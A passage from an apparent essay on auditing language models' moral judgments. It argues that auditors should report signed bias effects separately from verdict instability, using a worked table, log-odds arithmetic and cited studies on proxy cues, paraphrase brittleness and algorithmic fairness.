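The same thing can happen in a moral audit. Suppose two models judge nurses more mildly than car salespeople by the same amount, but one is much more brittle. The auditor tests each model on 200 dilemmas, with one paraphrase per dilemma. The paraphrases flip verdicts equally in both directions, and the shifts they cause are uncorrelated with the shifts caused by the cue edit.

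| | Steady model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts flipped by "nurse" | 7% | 25% |
| Verdicts flipped by paraphrase | 2% | 20% |
| Ratio of the two flip rates | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Excess shift towards "not wrong" | 5 points | 5 points |
| Standard error | 2.1 points | 4.7 points |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The two models favour nurses equally, but the noisy model also changes a fifth of its verdicts after a harmless rewording. An auditor using either the ratio or the p-value would therefore see evidence of the preference only in the steady model. A developer could help a model pass such an audit by making it less consistent, such as by raising its temperature. To measure the noisy model's shift as precisely as the steady one's, the auditor would need about five times as many dilemmas.

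For measures that ignore direction, more dilemmas don't solve the problem. Suppose that any edit shifts a verdict's log-odds by a typical amount s, up as often as down, and that the cue adds a constant shift c. The typical size of the shift after the cue edit, measured as a root mean square, is then

**√(s² + c²)**

If a cue shifts the log-odds by c = 0.5 on average and rewording adds zero-mean noise with standard deviation s = 0.2, the root-mean-square shift is 0.54 for the cue and 0.2 for a paraphrase. With the same c and s = 2, the shifts are 2.06 and 2. The cue's excess over the paraphrase falls from 0.34 to 0.06, although its effect on the log-odds is the same in both cases. A larger audit would only make the estimate of 0.06 more precise, and the cue could then be judged negligible in an equivalence test. The average signed shift is 0.5 in both models, so an equivalence test should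 use a signed measure if the suspected bias has a direction.

Auditors should therefore report the signed excess effect, with its interval, separately from the flip rates after the cue edit, after the control edit and after a simple repeat. Singh recommends something similar for compressed models, because a net change near zero can hide many individual changes. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, the two models had identical accuracy on a test, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

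### What a null result excuses

When a gender swap and a paraphrase flip about as many answers, Yang and colleagues consider it unwarranted to conclude that the model is "especially sensitive to patient gender". They are right that a raw flip rate can't show what caused the flips, but that doesn't make the model's behaviour acceptable. MedQA has one correct answer per question, so whenever an edit that shouldn't matter changes the model's diagnosis, at least one of the two diagnoses is wrong.

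Van Nuenen and Sachdeva see instability as a fairness problem in itself. They argue that if verdicts depend on how someone tells a story, the outcome may reflect skill at presentation more than the moral substance. People who write less well could then be at a disadvantage even if demographic cues have no effect on the model's verdicts.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured both proxy-cue sensitivity and general prompt brittleness in decisions about consumer complaints. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, with instructions to keep every fact. Three systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but on new complaints every group gap in how often customers received money was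 within half a percentage point. Two versions of the same complaint still led to different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time.

Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites for material changes to the facts. One flagged 3.3% of them and the other 11.7%, but the instability persisted among the rewrites that neither flagged. Priest therefore argues that audits should report gaps between groups separately from the instability of individual decisions.

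The two problems may also need different remedies. When Priest had every complaint rewritten in one plain style before GPT-4o-mini judged it, the gap shrank by 94% for education and 87% for social class, but individual decisions did not become more stable. A developer who learns only that a model is "biased" or "not biased" wouldn't know which problem to fix.

Whether instability wrongs the person judged is a separate moral question. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually does not. An employer who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces chooses arbitrarily, but applicants have no general right to a sensible selection rule, and many people regard lotteries as fair. Creel and Hellman make exceptions where other rights are at stake, as in criminal justice. They also object when one algorithm replaces many separate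 decision-makers, because it can shut the same person out of a whole sector. Standard fairness measures may not reveal this exclusion, since the people affected need not belong to any one group.

The argument about jobs and loans can be extended to moral verdicts. Sampling noise resembles a lottery, because anyone who asks again gets a new draw. Brittleness can be more systematic. If a widely used model gives harsher verdicts when a prompt contains a certain turn of phrase, people who write that way will get those verdicts wherever they ask. On this view, brittleness is more serious than sampling noise, which is another reason to report repeats and control edits separately. Unlike a loan decision, a moral verdict is also supposed to follow from what the person did. If a model calls Dana "wrong" when a friend offers her a ticket and "not wrong" when the friend offers her a seat, at least one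 of the verdicts lacks a good reason, whether or not it wrongs her.

A small bias can also matter because it consistently favours the same group. If a model judges a million quarrels involving nurses and the job makes it 1 percentage point more likely to excuse them, about 10,000 more nurses will get the milder verdict. Brittleness may change many more verdicts, but if those changes are balanced, they favour nobody on average. The nurse example is arithmetic, not an audit finding, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* similarly warns that effects too small for its tests to exclude could build up when a process runs repeatedly.

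The accumulation argument affects the choice of margin. A margin of 3 points would tolerate a net shift of almost 30,000 verdicts in a million, which may be acceptable for casual advice but hardly for parole decisions. The audit of 200 dilemmas doesn't establish even that margin, because its data are compatible with a shift of up to 5.8 points, or 58,000 verdicts in a million. Its null result is therefore weak evidence that the cue's effect is negligible in a model that many people use.
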